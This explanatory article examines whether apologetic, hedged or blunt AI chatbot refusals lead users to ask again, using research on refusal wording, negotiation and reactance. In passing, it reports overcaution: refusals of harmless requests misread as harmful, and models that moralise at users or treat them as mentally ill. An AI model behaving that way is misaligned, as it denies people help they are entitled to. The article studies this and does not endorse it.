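# Whether warm or hedged refusals invite repeated attempts

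## What makes a refusal warm, hedged or curt, and how chatbots refuse now

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests. A request may look dangerous or illegal, break a rule set by the assistant's maker, or be something the assistant can't do. A refusal here means any reply that does not deliver what the user asked for, even if it offers something else. Some assistants apologise and sympathise, some sound unsure, some explain at length, and some just say no.

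People disagree about how a refusal's wording affects the user's next message. One view is that soft wording sounds like an opening, so users rephrase, plead and push. Another is that curt wording causes the same behaviour, because it insults people or sets off reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to have taken away. A third is that tone matters little so long as the answer is plain and stays the same when the user asks again. The first view depends on negotiability, which is the chance, as the requester sees it, that asking again will change the answer. Curt wording could prompt repeated attempts even when the requester sees no such chance, because an insulted user may push back anyway.

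### Regret and doubt

A "soft" refusal can mean a warm one or a hedged one, and the dispute over repeated attempts requires distinguishing them. A warm refusal adds apology, regret, sympathy or goodwill. A hedged refusal makes the decision sound uncertain, as in "I don't think I can help with that". A refusal can be warm without being hedged, as when a landlord writes "I'm so sorry, the flat has gone".

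The philosopher John Searle, quoted by Monash University's linguistics department, listed committing ourselves and expressing our feelings as different things people do with language, and added that we often do several in a single utterance. "I'm sorry, I can't" is an example. Linguists who classify refusals separate the parts similarly. CARLA's *Refusals*, a teaching page from a language-research centre at the University of Minnesota, follows a 1990 classification by Leslie Beebe and colleagues. It classes "I'm sorry" as regret and "I'm not sure" as avoidance, along with silence, jokes and changes of topic. Indiana University's *Refusals* likewise puts "I don't think it's possible" under its own heading, separate from apologies.

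The catalogues differ on some points. CARLA counts "I don't think so" as a direct refusal, like "I can't", and in spoken English it often is one. Listeners can usually tell from tone of voice whether the refusal is direct. Chat text has no tone of voice, so the same words may well seem less final there than in speech.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a doctor's note for an employer, saying that the user had flu on Monday. The table gives four refusals, and each column, read from top to bottom, is one complete reply.

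| Part | Warm and clear | Warm and hedged | Curt and clear | Curt and hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | I'm sorry. | I'm sorry. | | |
| Sympathy | Explaining an absence to a strict manager is stressful. | Explaining an absence to a strict manager is stressful. | | |
| Hedge | | I don't think | | I don't think |
| Decision | I can't write this note. | I can write this note. | I can't write this note. | I can write this note. |
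| Reason | It has to come from a doctor who saw you. | It has to come from a doctor who saw you. | | |
| Alternative | I can help you write to your manager in your own name. | I can help you write to your manager in your own name. | | |
| Moral comment | | | | |

Three words turn the clear version into the hedged one, with or without the apology. A clear refusal leaves no doubt about what the assistant will not do, whatever its tone. A curt refusal is brief and gives no apology, reason or alternative, so it too can be clear or hedged. Where a source doesn't separate warm refusals from hedged ones, "soft refusal" is the only accurate label for what it measured.

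The bottom row is empty because none of the four needs it, but real assistants often fill it. If "Forging a medical note is dishonest" were added to either warm version, the user would get an apology and a rebuke in one message. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed chatbot refusals of unsafe requests and found that they open contritely and then regulate the user's morals. Adding the same sentence to a curt refusal supplies a reason, so the reply is no longer curt, but it may be much more annoying.

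Developers can change these parts independently. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the researchers wrote 15 versions of the refusing sentence in formal, concise, empathetic and principle-driven styles, and left the explanation that followed it unchanged. They then trained models on these refusals and measured whether the models turned away harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Varied phrasing reduced that error compared with one stock sentence, though training on the explanation alone, with no refusing sentence, reduced it further. The experiment did not involve users, but it shows that a company could change only the warmth of a refusal while keeping the decision and the reason fixed, which is the comparison needed to test whether warmth invites repeated attempts.

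Regret may suggest doubt even when the wording contains none. CARLA notes that when people refuse, delay and softening can imply that they would have agreed if they could. Liao and Bresnahan's 1996 comparison of Chinese and American refusals found that Chinese speakers rarely said "I'd like to" before refusing, for fear that the phrase would oblige them to comply. So readers may see hedging in a refusal that the definitions class as warm.

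A chatbot's apology may not be a real apology. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out in *Chatbot apologies* that to apologize is to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, and they doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can do any of this. But the user's next message depends on how the user takes the apology, and a person can respond to "I'm sorry" without having a view on whether machines feel remorse.

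### Face

Most research on why refusals sting goes back to *Politeness*, in which the linguists Brown and Levinson (1987) built a general model of polite speech from detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English. Its central idea is face, a term they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman, close in meaning to the "face" in "losing face". eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, a university teaching page, quotes their definitions of two kinds of face. Positive face is the wish that one's wants "be desirable to at least some others", in practice the wish to be liked and approved of. Negative face is the wish that one's actions "be unimpeded by others". Anything that damages either is a face threat.

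A refusal can do both kinds of damage. It withholds approval from what the requester wanted, and it blocks what the requester was about to do. The parts in the table add to the damage or reduce it, sometimes unexpectedly. Criticism threatens the requester's positive face. An apology soothes roughly because the refuser loses some positive face too. On Brown and Levinson's account, offers, suggestions and advice threaten the hearer's negative face, because they steer the hearer or create a small debt. An assistant that answers the request for a doctor's note with "Let's draft an honest email instead" is helping the user but also telling them what to do.

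How much softening people expect in a refusal depends on where they live. For *The Pragmatics of Refusing a Request in Italian and American English*, Verzella and Tommaso (2020) had student collaborators ask 50 students in North Dakota and 50 in southern Italy to join a conversation group that met three times a week, a commitment most would want to decline. The Americans relied on praise and encouragement, while the Italians gave long explanations with apologies. Verzella and Tommaso also describe Brown and Levinson's politeness model as plainly Anglocentric, a criticism Chinese and Japanese scholars had made before them. If a chatbot refuses everyone in the same style, its apology may seem excessive to some users and barely sufficient to others.

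### Which retries are a problem

A retry is any further attempt at the refused request, whether the user repeats it, rephrases it, adds context or applies pressure. Developers should want many of these retries, because some refusals are mistakes that only a retry can correct. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of someone who asks how to break into the car detailing business and is refused because the model misreads the question as being about breaking into cars. The user can correct this by replying, "I mean I want to start a company that cleans cars."

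Some refusals should lead to a second attempt. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories by cause and broadly separates requests a model should not fulfil from those it cannot. If an assistant says it cannot summarise a document because it hasn't received it, the user should attach it and ask again.

Escalation is a retry that raises the pressure through pleading, distress, anger or threats, without new relevant information. An example is "Please, I'm begging you, just write the note." A user who writes "My doctor did see me on Monday, and her receptionist asked me to draft the wording for her to sign" is not escalating, even if upset, because the new information changes the request. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A user can invent the receptionist, and the assistant cannot check. A user can also rephrase three times without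 pleading or explaining, which is persistent but hardly adds pressure.

This affects how to interpret any count of retries. If refusals with a reason drew more second attempts than refusals without one, users might have spotted an argument to attack, or they might equally have learned which fact was missing and supplied it. A raw retry rate would not show which explanation was right, and the two would call for opposite changes to the wording.

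### What current refusals look like

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how chatbots now refuse. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family, collecting 3,200 replies. Only 12 of the 16 models are distinct, because four were run a second time in reasoning mode and counted separately. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to defamation. They included 132 from SORRY-Bench, a test set built to measure refusals, and 68 from a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

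Li and colleagues labelled each reply in three layers. In the bottom layer, they recorded whether the model complied fully, partially or not at all. They judged this by what the reply provided, since a model may say it is refusing and then provide what the user asked for. If the reply provided nothing the user wanted, they recorded the reason in the next layer. A refusal could be bare (no reason) or based on capacity ("I don't have access"), policy ("my guidelines won't allow it") or ethics (the act is harmful, improper or illegal). In the top layer, they recorded whether the wording made the refusal explicit or left the user to infer it, and which of 11 other features it included, such as an apology, a hedge, empathy, an outright judgement that the request is wrong, or either of two kinds of alternative.

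Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies by hand. They agreed perfectly on action and reason and almost perfectly on wording. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was tested against the labels they settled on, then used to label all 3,200 replies. In the test, it matched the human labels on 95% of actions and 94% of reasons. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 for apologies but only 0.59 for "normative suggestions", where a reply proposes a different course as the better one. The figures for apology are therefore reliable, and those for the subtler kinds of moralising are less so. A second collection in August, with 262 prompts and 13 of the models, gave nearly the same profile of features for each model.

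The models refused in 77% of cases and complied at least partly in 21%. In most of the remainder, a safety filter blocked the exchange before the model produced any text. Of the refusals, 90% were explicit. The models cited ethics in 70% of refusals, policy in 6% and lack of capacity in 1%, and gave no reason in 23%. They offered to help with something else in 55% and supplied a safer substitute in 39%. Supplying a substitute is close to what OpenAI researchers call safe completion, a reply that gives as much help as is safe and withholds the harmful part.

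Li and colleagues found no hedges in any of the 16 models. This figure bears most directly on the worry about soft wording, but it was checked less thoroughly than the others. The hand-labelled sample contained no hedges either, so nobody tested whether GPT-5.5 would catch one. GPT-5.5 was given an example (an old Vicuna model's reply, "I'm not sure I can answer it"), but was also instructed to leave out any feature it was uncertain about. When Li and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 over the same 100 replies as a second judge, it flagged one hedge that the humans and GPT-5.5 had not. A few hedges may have been missed, but a large number seems very unlikely, given that two people read 77 refusals from a spread of models and found none.

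A refusal without hedges can still be unclear. The remaining 10% were implicit, with phrases such as "I do not condone" or "I don't feel comfortable", which express disapproval or discomfort but leave the user to infer the decision. In Qwen3-8B, the implicit share was around a third.

The averages also hide large differences between models, as these percentages of each model's refusals show.

| Model (standard mode) | Apology | No reason given | Calls the request wrong | Offers other help | Supplies a substitute |
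|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 92 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 23 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4 | 9 | 61 | 85 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40 | 1 | 88 | 76 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 78 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 4 | 82 | 71 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 | 91 | 13 | 67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 25 | 10 | 78 | 56 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 77 | 11 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 18 | 72 | 52 | 45 |

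OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. Li and colleagues leave open whether the companies intended this, to make refusals sound more decisive, or whether it was a side effect of training for something else. On this evidence, the decline is not industry-wide. Qwen3-32B still apologised in 61% of refusals, and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which are older than most of the others, never did.

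The curt refusals that people complain about have also become uncommon. Three older models, GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1s, produced more than two thirds of the refusals that gave no reason. Across the other 13 configurations, only about 9% of refusals lacked one. Even GPT-4o's stock reply, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", is not curt by the definition above, because it apologises, although few people would call it warm. The typical refusal from a recent model fits none of the four columns in the earlier table. It is clear, doesn't apologise, tells the user that the request is wrong, and offers something else. It threatens the user's positive face by criticising the request and, more mildly, their negative face by steering them to an alternative, and it does little to soften either.

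Refusals that still express sympathy can also alienate users. Li and colleagues found several empathetic refusals of violent and sexual requests in which the model treated the user as ill. Asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised, refused, and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. This counts as empathy under the study's labels, but a user who wanted the detail for a crime novel would probably feel accused. Li and colleagues suggest that people who feel condemned may contest the refusal.

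Advising models to stop hedging would change very little on plainly harmful prompts, because they no longer hedge on them or never did. This is much less certain for other prompts. Li and colleagues kept only prompts that an automated safety classifier had marked as unsafe, which give a model little reason to sound unsure. A model would more naturally express doubt about a request that could be innocent, such as a question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller. The closest category, specialised advice, had ten prompts, and the models refused fewer than half the time. There were also few emotional requests. Fifteen prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, and refusals of these were the most apologetic and sympathetic, though about 40% still called the request wrong. The newest models in the sample are also older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two models that graded them. Finally,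 every prompt was an opening message, so the results don't show how models word a refusal after a user has pleaded with them.

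## The case that soft refusals invite further attempts

People seldom say how firm a refusal is, so others judge it by the wording. An employee who is refused Friday off can't tell whether the manager is applying a strict rule or just hoping not to be asked again. "No, we're short-staffed on Friday" sounds settled, but "I'm really sorry, I'm not sure I can manage that" sounds as if the manager is still deciding, so it's reasonable for the employee to ask again. Those who think soft refusals invite retries hold that people bring this habit to chatbots.

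### When asking again is worth it

Under a simple rule, a requester tries again when pV is greater than c. Here p is the requester's estimate of the chance that another attempt will work, which is a numerical measure of negotiability. V is the value of getting the answer, and c is the time, effort or embarrassment of asking again, measured in the same units as V.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor's note is worth 10 to the user, asking again has a downside of 2, and the user initially thinks a retry has a 0.10 chance of working. The expected gain from a retry, pV, is then 1, which is less than 2, so they stop. They would ask again only if p were above 0.20.

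The wording of a refusal can change the user's decision. Suppose the user pictures 100 refusers, 10 of whom would give in if pressed. Six of those 10 word their refusals softly, as do 18 of the 90 who would never give in, so soft wording is three times as likely from a refuser who would yield (60% against 20%). A user who has just read a soft refusal is therefore dealing with one of 24 people, 6 of whom would yield. Their estimate of p rises to 0.25, pV rises to 2.5, and they retry. The softer wording has led a user who would have stopped to try again, although the note is worth no more and asking is no easier.

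This is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds (1 to 9) by the ratio of the two likelihoods (3) to get new odds of 3 to 9. The result depends heavily on that ratio. If soft wording were only twice as likely from a refuser who would yield as from one who wouldn't, p would reach 0.18 and the user would still stop. If both kinds of refuser apologised equally often, p would stay at 0.10 after an apology. Whether listeners hear politeness as doubt is therefore an empirical question.

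The argument may also explain why some users plead when they retry. A hedge such as "I don't think I can" suggests that the refuser is unsure, so the obvious response is to supply an argument or a missing fact. Regret suggests that the refuser dislikes saying no, so the user might try to make refusing more painful by describing how desperate they are. On this account, warm refusals would tend to draw escalation, and hedged ones rephrasing and added context.

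### Warm and firm offers

The closest well-measured case is bargaining. A buyer who offers $250 is refusing to pay more, and the seller has to guess whether that refusal will last. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (2019), Jeong, Minson and colleagues kept the opening offer fixed and varied the wording around it.

They first looked at how warm and tough messages differ. They asked people online to write to the seller of a used iPhone and offer $115, telling half of them that warm and friendly buyers get better deals and the other half that tough and firm buyers do. Among the 355 who followed the instructions, the warm writers wrote longer messages (53 words on average, against 38) with more greetings, thanks, indirect requests and qualifying language.

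The researchers used these features to write three warm templates and three tough ones. In spring 2017 they sent the messages, under the name Riley Johnson, to people selling iPhones in 15 American cities on Craigslist, a classified-ads site. Every message offered 80% of the asking price. The table shows the percentage of the 775 sellers in the analysis who responded in each way. The counteroffer figures are the total who showed any flexibility minus those who accepted.

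| Seller's response | Warm message | Tough message |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Made a counteroffer | 22.8 | 17.6 |
| Wrote back to reject it | 14.4 | 24.1 |
| Did not reply | 54.1 | 45.4 |

Sellers were about equally willing to lower their price for tough and warm buyers, but those who did gave tough buyers 75% of the discount they had asked for and warm buyers 66%. Jeong and colleagues value the difference at $35 a phone, which looks too high. The average asking price was $435, so the average buyer was asking for about $87 off, and 9% of that is roughly $8.

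A counteroffer is the closest thing here to a retry, since the seller is asking for more than the buyer has offered. Warm messages drew more counteroffers, as the theory predicts, though a five-point gap in a sample this size could be chance. But sellers who wrote back to reject the price were also holding out, and tough messages drew many more of those replies. In total, 42% of sellers who got a tough message pushed back, compared with 37% of those who got a warm one. The field experiment is therefore much better evidence that softness costs the buyer money than that it draws more pushback.

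In the laboratory experiment, pairs of strangers carried out whole negotiations by online chat over an antique sugar bowl, with a bonus of up to $2 each that depended on the price. The researchers told every buyer to open at $250, and told half to be warm and half to be tough. They analyzed 70 pairs after excluding others for problems such as technical faults or a wrong opening offer. Warm buyers paid $397 on average and tough buyers $347.

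Those final prices partly reflect what the buyers did later, when they were free to raise their offers. The sellers' first counteroffers are better evidence because every buyer had offered the same amount before them. Sellers asked warm buyers for $471 and tough buyers for $414. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), but it is what we would expect if sellers took warmth as a sign that the buyer would raise the offer.

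Jeong and colleagues explain it in roughly that way, arguing that politeness makes a buyer seem less dominant and more dependent on the seller, who then presses harder. A separate group of 103 readers rated the tough opening messages as much more dominant. The researchers also raise a rival explanation, that sellers may have found tough buyers unpleasant and conceded to get rid of them. In the retry rule, that would mean tough wording raises c and leaves p unchanged. However, sellers in the laboratory reported enjoying the two kinds of buyer equally, which counts against this explanation. Direct evidence on p is missing because, although the researchers asked sellers right after the opening message to guess the most the buyer would pay, the article does not report the guesses.

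A larger problem with applying this to refusals is that the messages differed in more than warmth. In one pair, the buyer called the price firm and threatened to move on in the tough version, but asked whether there was "any chance" of a sale at that price in the warm one. In a second pair, the buyer stated the offer in the tough version and asked whether the seller would be "willing to accept" it in the warm one. The experiment therefore mostly compared warm, hedged wording with curt, clear wording, so the result applies to soft refusals in general rather than to warmth alone. The third pair comes closer to isolating warmth. The buyer calls the price an "absolute limit" in both versions, then adds that it is nonnegotiable in the tough one and "I'm sorry to say" in the warm one. Jeong and colleagues report no separate result for that pair. The journal hosts their replication files, so someone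 could probably check, although a third of the sample may be too small to show much.

There is also an unresolved question about the paper's data. Its fourth author is Francesca Gino, whom Harvard put on leave in June 2023 after an 18-month investigation into data tampering. Harvard asked for four of her articles to be retracted, but not this one. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of her collaborators then set up Many Co-Authors, a website where co-authors state who collected the data for each study. On the site's page for the 2019 paper, Jeong, Minson and Michael Yeomans each say Gino took no part in collecting data for any of the paper's four studies. These statements are self-reported, and Minson is one of the site's six creators.

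In November 2023 Yeomans wrote there that the authors were carrying out a full, independent audit and would post a link when it was finished. In July 2026 the page still linked only to the planning document, and no completed audit seems to be public. A different Gino paper's co-authors had posted their own internal audit by March 2024, as Many Co-Authors' *Living #20* shows. The journal's page for *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations* carried no retraction notice in June 2026, so the findings stand, but without the check the authors thought worth doing.

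Jeong and colleagues also showed 144 people pairs of opening messages from the sugar bowl experiment, one warm and one tough, and paid them for guessing which buyer had got the better deal. They were right 33% of the time when they picked the warm message and 73% of the time when they picked the tough one. Most of us seem to expect warmth to be rewarded, and a developer choosing how an assistant should say no could easily make the same mistake.

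### Opponents who say they feel bad

An older set of experiments separates emotion from firmness better. In *Supplication and appeasement in conflict and negotiation*, Van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead (2006) had Amsterdam students sell a batch of mobile phones to a buyer who was, unknown to them, a computer. Students negotiated the price, warranty and service contract, and could earn up to 760 points. The buyer made everyone the same six offers. After the first, third and fifth rounds, students read a note supposedly from the buyer announcing the next offer. In four of the five groups, the note also expressed an emotion.

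By the sixth round, students were demanding 492 points from an unemotional buyer, 527 from a regretful one, and 573 from a guilty one. They conceded less to a buyer who seemed to feel bad about the offer, even though the offers were identical. They also formed a better impression of guilty and regretful buyers than of disappointed or worried ones, so a buyer could make a good impression and still face high demands.

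The second experiment comes close to measuring p. Van Kleef and colleagues worried that their first guilt note, in which the buyer felt guilty "for not having conceded more", had hinted at a concession to come, so they tested it against a note that simply said "I feel guilty". The shorter note had about the same effect. Students demanded 536 points after it, 524 after the longer one and 430 from an unemotional buyer. Both guilt groups also expected the buyer to be more generous in later rounds, so the expression of guilt had raised their estimate of what they would get by holding out.

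The evidence is weaker for regret, which is closer to the chatbot's "I'm sorry, I can't". Van Kleef and colleagues grouped the guilty and regretful buyers when comparing them with the unemotional buyer, and did not report a test of regret alone. They found that regret had a smaller effect than guilt. The first regret note read "I am sorry that I haven't conceded more", which has the same hint of a concession to come, and they never repeated the test without that hint. Regret also differs from guilt because a guilty buyer accepts having taken too much, while someone who regrets a refusal may think it was entirely right.

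In two further experiments, the effect depended on trust. Students who scored high on a trust questionnaire demanded an average of 586 points from a guilty buyer and 510 from a disappointed one, while less trusting students demanded almost the same from both (537 and 531). In the final experiment, the researchers told some students that a personality test had shown the buyer to be cooperative, and others that it had shown the buyer to be competitive. Guilt raised demands on the cooperative buyer but made no difference to demands on the competitive one.

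Chatbot users could resemble either group. An assistant presents itself as helpful, which should make it seem cooperative. But a user who has read the same apology many times may take it as a stock phrase and would then probably ignore it, as the distrustful students ignored the buyer's guilt.

The same experiments suggest why a refused person might try pleading. Students conceded more to buyers who expressed disappointment or worry. In the sixth round they demanded 435 points from the disappointed buyer and 422 from the worried one, compared with 492 from the unemotional buyer. Again, this held only when they trusted the other side. People who have sometimes gotten their way by showing distress in ordinary life have a reason to try it on an assistant that sounds sympathetic.

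### Siri's reply to insults

The worry about soft replies from machines is older than today's chatbots. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, named its 2019 report *I'd Blush if I Could* after the reply Apple's voice assistant Siri used to give when a user called it a sexist name. The report argued that coy replies from assistants with female voices reinforce the idea that women should put up with abuse. It drew on a 2017 test in which the news site Quartz verbally harassed four leading assistants. According to Scroll.in's *Digital voice assistants like Siri and Alexa encourage gender bias*, the report said that the assistants on average either dodged the abuse playfully or responded positively.

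Apple rewrote the line. EQUALS, the digital-skills coalition that published the report with UNESCO, gives the reply as of April 2019 as "I don't know how to respond to that". Leaked Apple documents, reported by *The Guardian* and described by The Daily Dot, have a firmer version, "I won't respond to that", which clearly refuses instead of claiming not to know what to say. UNESCO wanted something firmer still. Its suggestions included "no" and "that is not appropriate", according to The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias*.

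There seem to be no published figures on whether users insulted Siri less after the change. Any drop could also be partly due to Apple no longer giving Siri a female voice by default, which The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default* reports. The episode shows that people worried about soft replies and that Apple acted, but it doesn't show that soft replies cause users to repeat the abuse.

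Harassment is also a poor analogy for a refused request. Someone who insults Siri for fun wants a funny reply, and "I'd blush if I could" is one, so they may repeat the insult. A user who asks for a doctor's note and is told "I'm so sorry" gets nothing they wanted, unless they also wanted sympathy.

### How far haggling resembles a refused request

Bargainers expect each other to move from their opening prices. In the sugar bowl experiment, buyers' instructions let them pay up to $500 and still come out ahead, so a seller who pressed a warm buyer was often right to do so. Van Kleef and colleagues' simulated buyer improved its offer in every round, which taught students that waiting brought better offers. In the Craigslist study, the researchers skipped any seller whose advert said the price was firm, so every seller they messaged was at least potentially open to haggling.

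An assistant that refuses to forge a doctor's note is usually applying a policy set before the user arrived. If the user knows this, p starts low, and soft wording raises it only a little. With the earlier numbers, a user who started at 0.02 would rise to only about 0.06 after reading a soft refusal, far below the 0.20 needed to make a retry worthwhile. They would have to start at about 0.08 or higher to end up above 0.20. The bargaining results should therefore apply best to users who already think the assistant might give way, perhaps because it has done so before. Whether retries actually succeed is a separate question, but users' past results with them would directly affect p.

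The cost of asking again is also lower for a chatbot user than for a seller, who may lose the sale by pushing too hard. A chatbot rarely ends the conversation, and another message takes a few seconds. If that cost were 0.5 instead of 2, the user in the example would retry at the original p of 0.10, before the wording had any effect. They would even retry after a firm refusal, though only just. In the group of 100 imagined refusers, 4 of the 76 who avoid soft wording would still yield, which puts p at about 0.05 and pV at 0.53. The ease of retrying could therefore produce a great deal of repeated asking that developers would wrongly blame on soft wording.

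A person who sounds sorry when refusing may be wavering. An apology from a chatbot can be weaker evidence of this, because one company sets the style for millions of conversations. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals of harmful requests in Li and colleagues' sample, so a user who had noticed the pattern should have learned almost nothing from an apology about whether the model would give way. Most users see only their own few refusals, though, and may still read "I'm sorry" as they would from a colleague. If a model hedged only in doubtful cases, users would be right to treat the hedge as a sign that the answer might change.

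## The case that curt refusals provoke further attempts

People sometimes argue with a refusal they expect to stand. A customer whose bank clerk says "No" and looks past them to the next person may argue for another five minutes because leaving quietly would feel worse. Those who think curt refusals provoke retries expect chatbot users to behave the same way. They say a blunt no threatens the user's face, arouses reactance, and leaves a user with a harmless purpose thinking the assistant has misread them.

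### Asking again with little hope

The earlier retry rule does not account for the person in the bank, because it includes only what the user might gain by retrying. If we add a term r for the satisfaction of resisting, measured in the same units as V and c, the user retries when pV + r is greater than c.

Suppose again that the doctor's note is worth 10 and the effort of asking again is 2. After a firm refusal, p is about 0.05, so pV is 0.5, and without r the user stops. If the bluntness also annoys them enough to make r 1.6, the total is 2.1 and they try again, although they expect to fail 19 times out of 20. Any r above 1.5 would have the same effect.

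Replacing a soft refusal with a curt one may therefore both lower p and raise r. In the earlier example, soft wording raised pV to 2.5. Curt wording gives 0.5 plus r, so it creates more pressure to retry than soft wording only if r is above 2. That would take quite a lot of annoyance, but much less can prompt a retry when asking again takes little effort. If the effort of sending another message is only 0.5 and the user puts p at 0.02, an r of just over 0.3 is enough to make retrying worthwhile, and mild irritation might supply that.

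The two terms also predict different second messages. A user who thinks the answer might change should offer whatever seems most likely to change it, such as a missing fact or a better argument. A user who mainly wants to resist can do so by pasting the same request again or adding an insult.

### Face threat and the wish to persist

Johnson, Roloff and Riffee (2004) studied refusals between people and found that greater threats to the requester's positive and negative face were associated with a stronger desire to persist and more use of persuasion. Specific face threats did not appear to be related to the requester's use of forgiving statements. The abstract gives no sample size, effect sizes or description of how participants encountered the refusals, so it's hard to say how strong this evidence is.

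Insult also may not explain the result. "I don't feel like it" is a greater threat to face than "I'm abroad that week", but it is also easier to overcome, since the person only has to change their mind. Requesters might persist more after the first refusal because another attempt is more likely to succeed, not because they want to retaliate. Separating the two explanations would require refusals that differ in how insulting they are but sound equally open to change.

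*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) describes research by Johnson on refusing a friend's request with words such as "can", "may" and "could". People saw these refusals as polite, but the wording did not necessarily deter them from asking again. This finding fits the face account less well, because politer wording should have helped if damage to face were the main cause of persistence.

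### Why the next message is ruder

Communication researchers call an unexplained refusal a rebuff. The rebuff effect is the tendency of people who began politely to become less polite on their next attempt. Cruz (2015), in *Anger, Goals, and Compliance-Gaining*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, lists examples from parents dealing with misbehaving children, managers dealing with staff, and campaigners recruiting volunteers. A curt refusal is a rebuff because it gives no reason. GPT-4o's apologetic stock reply is also a rebuff, which suggests that "I'm sorry" alone would not prevent the effect.

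Hample and Dallinger (1998) compared two explanations for why people become less polite after a rebuff. People might run out of polite things to say, or they might lower their standards for what is acceptable. After one or two rebuffs, participants became more willing to use very impolite messages but remained just as willing to use very polite ones. Hample and Dallinger concluded from this that participants had lowered their standards rather than run out of polite options.

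Anger is a plausible reason for the drop. In three experiments that Mikolic, Parker and Pruitt published in 1997, participants dealt with someone secretly working for the researchers who refused to cooperate. The participants' tactics escalated steadily from simple requests towards threats. Cruz reanalysed the correlations to test whether blame leads to anger and anger leads to escalation. If so, and if blame has no separate effect, the correlation between blame and escalation should equal the blame–anger correlation multiplied by the anger–escalation correlation.

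| Experiment | Participants | Blame and anger | Anger and escalation | Blame and escalation, predicted | Blame and escalation, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruitt and colleagues, first | 67 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pruitt and colleagues, second | 59 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Mikolic and colleagues | 69 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The fit is close, but with about 65 people per experiment, many other patterns would fit too. Anger's correlation with escalation was also only 0.33 to 0.39, so it accounts for just 11% to 15% of the variation in how far people escalated.

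Cruz then ran an experiment that looks more like a chat with an assistant. Seventy-one students typed instructions by instant message to a partner who was supposed to copy a drawing onto a whiteboard. The partner was a confederate who, for some students, kept making mistakes until the task failed. Cruz concluded that anger explained changes in the tone of messages better than changes in people's goals did. But only six of about 2,100 messages were reprimands, and four students sent them all. The students had just met their partner in person, and most of those whose partner sabotaged the task still said that the team had done well on at least one drawing. People may be less patient with software, but the experiment gives reason not to assume that frustration in a text chat quickly turns into abuse.

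A larger gap between this research and the claim about retries is that the rebuff effect concerns how people ask again, not whether they do. Cruz's model explicitly excludes anyone who gives up. Curt refusals could make retries rarer overall but the remaining ones nastier, and a developer who saw only the angry messages would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

### Reactance to a chatbot

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. People feel reactance when something threatens or removes a freedom they believe they have, and it pushes them to restore that freedom, often by doing what someone told them not to do.

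On this definition, a refusal provokes reactance only if the person believed they had the freedom it takes away. Someone who has talked to an assistant about everything for months may feel they have lost a great deal, while someone who asks for a forged doctor's note on the off chance loses nothing they felt entitled to. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed people who use chatbots for mental health support. One of them, who thought of ChatGPT as a friend, recalled reacting to a refusal with "how dare you?" and "You're not supposed to limit our conversation". Reactance should therefore depend on users' expectations as well as on the wording of the refusal.

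Cox and colleagues directly measured reactance to a chatbot. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine intending to do something unwise or antisocial, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, or not voting. Participants told a chatbot about the plan, and it tried to correct them in one of three styles. In the direct style, it said things like "You should not buy a new larger television." In the polite style, it suggested an alternative and left the choice open. In the third, it let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, as in "you're opting for a um, perhaps not the most health-conscious choice". Each person went through two scenarios, then rated their reactions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

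| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message made me angry | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| The message threatened my freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| The message was persuasive | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The direct and polite versions differed by 0.70 standard deviations on anger and 0.77 on threat to freedom, which are fairly large gaps for psychology. But the absolute levels were low, and even people who got the direct version mostly disagreed that it had angered them, so r was probably small for the typical participant and large for a few.

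Those few described reactance clearly. One said the direct chatbot made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct", and added, "I don't want a technological parent". Another objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". After the direct message, 52% of responses described no effect on the person's plans, compared with 27% after the polite one. But that category combines people who were indifferent to the message with people who became more set on their plans, and Cox and colleagues do not report how many were in each group.

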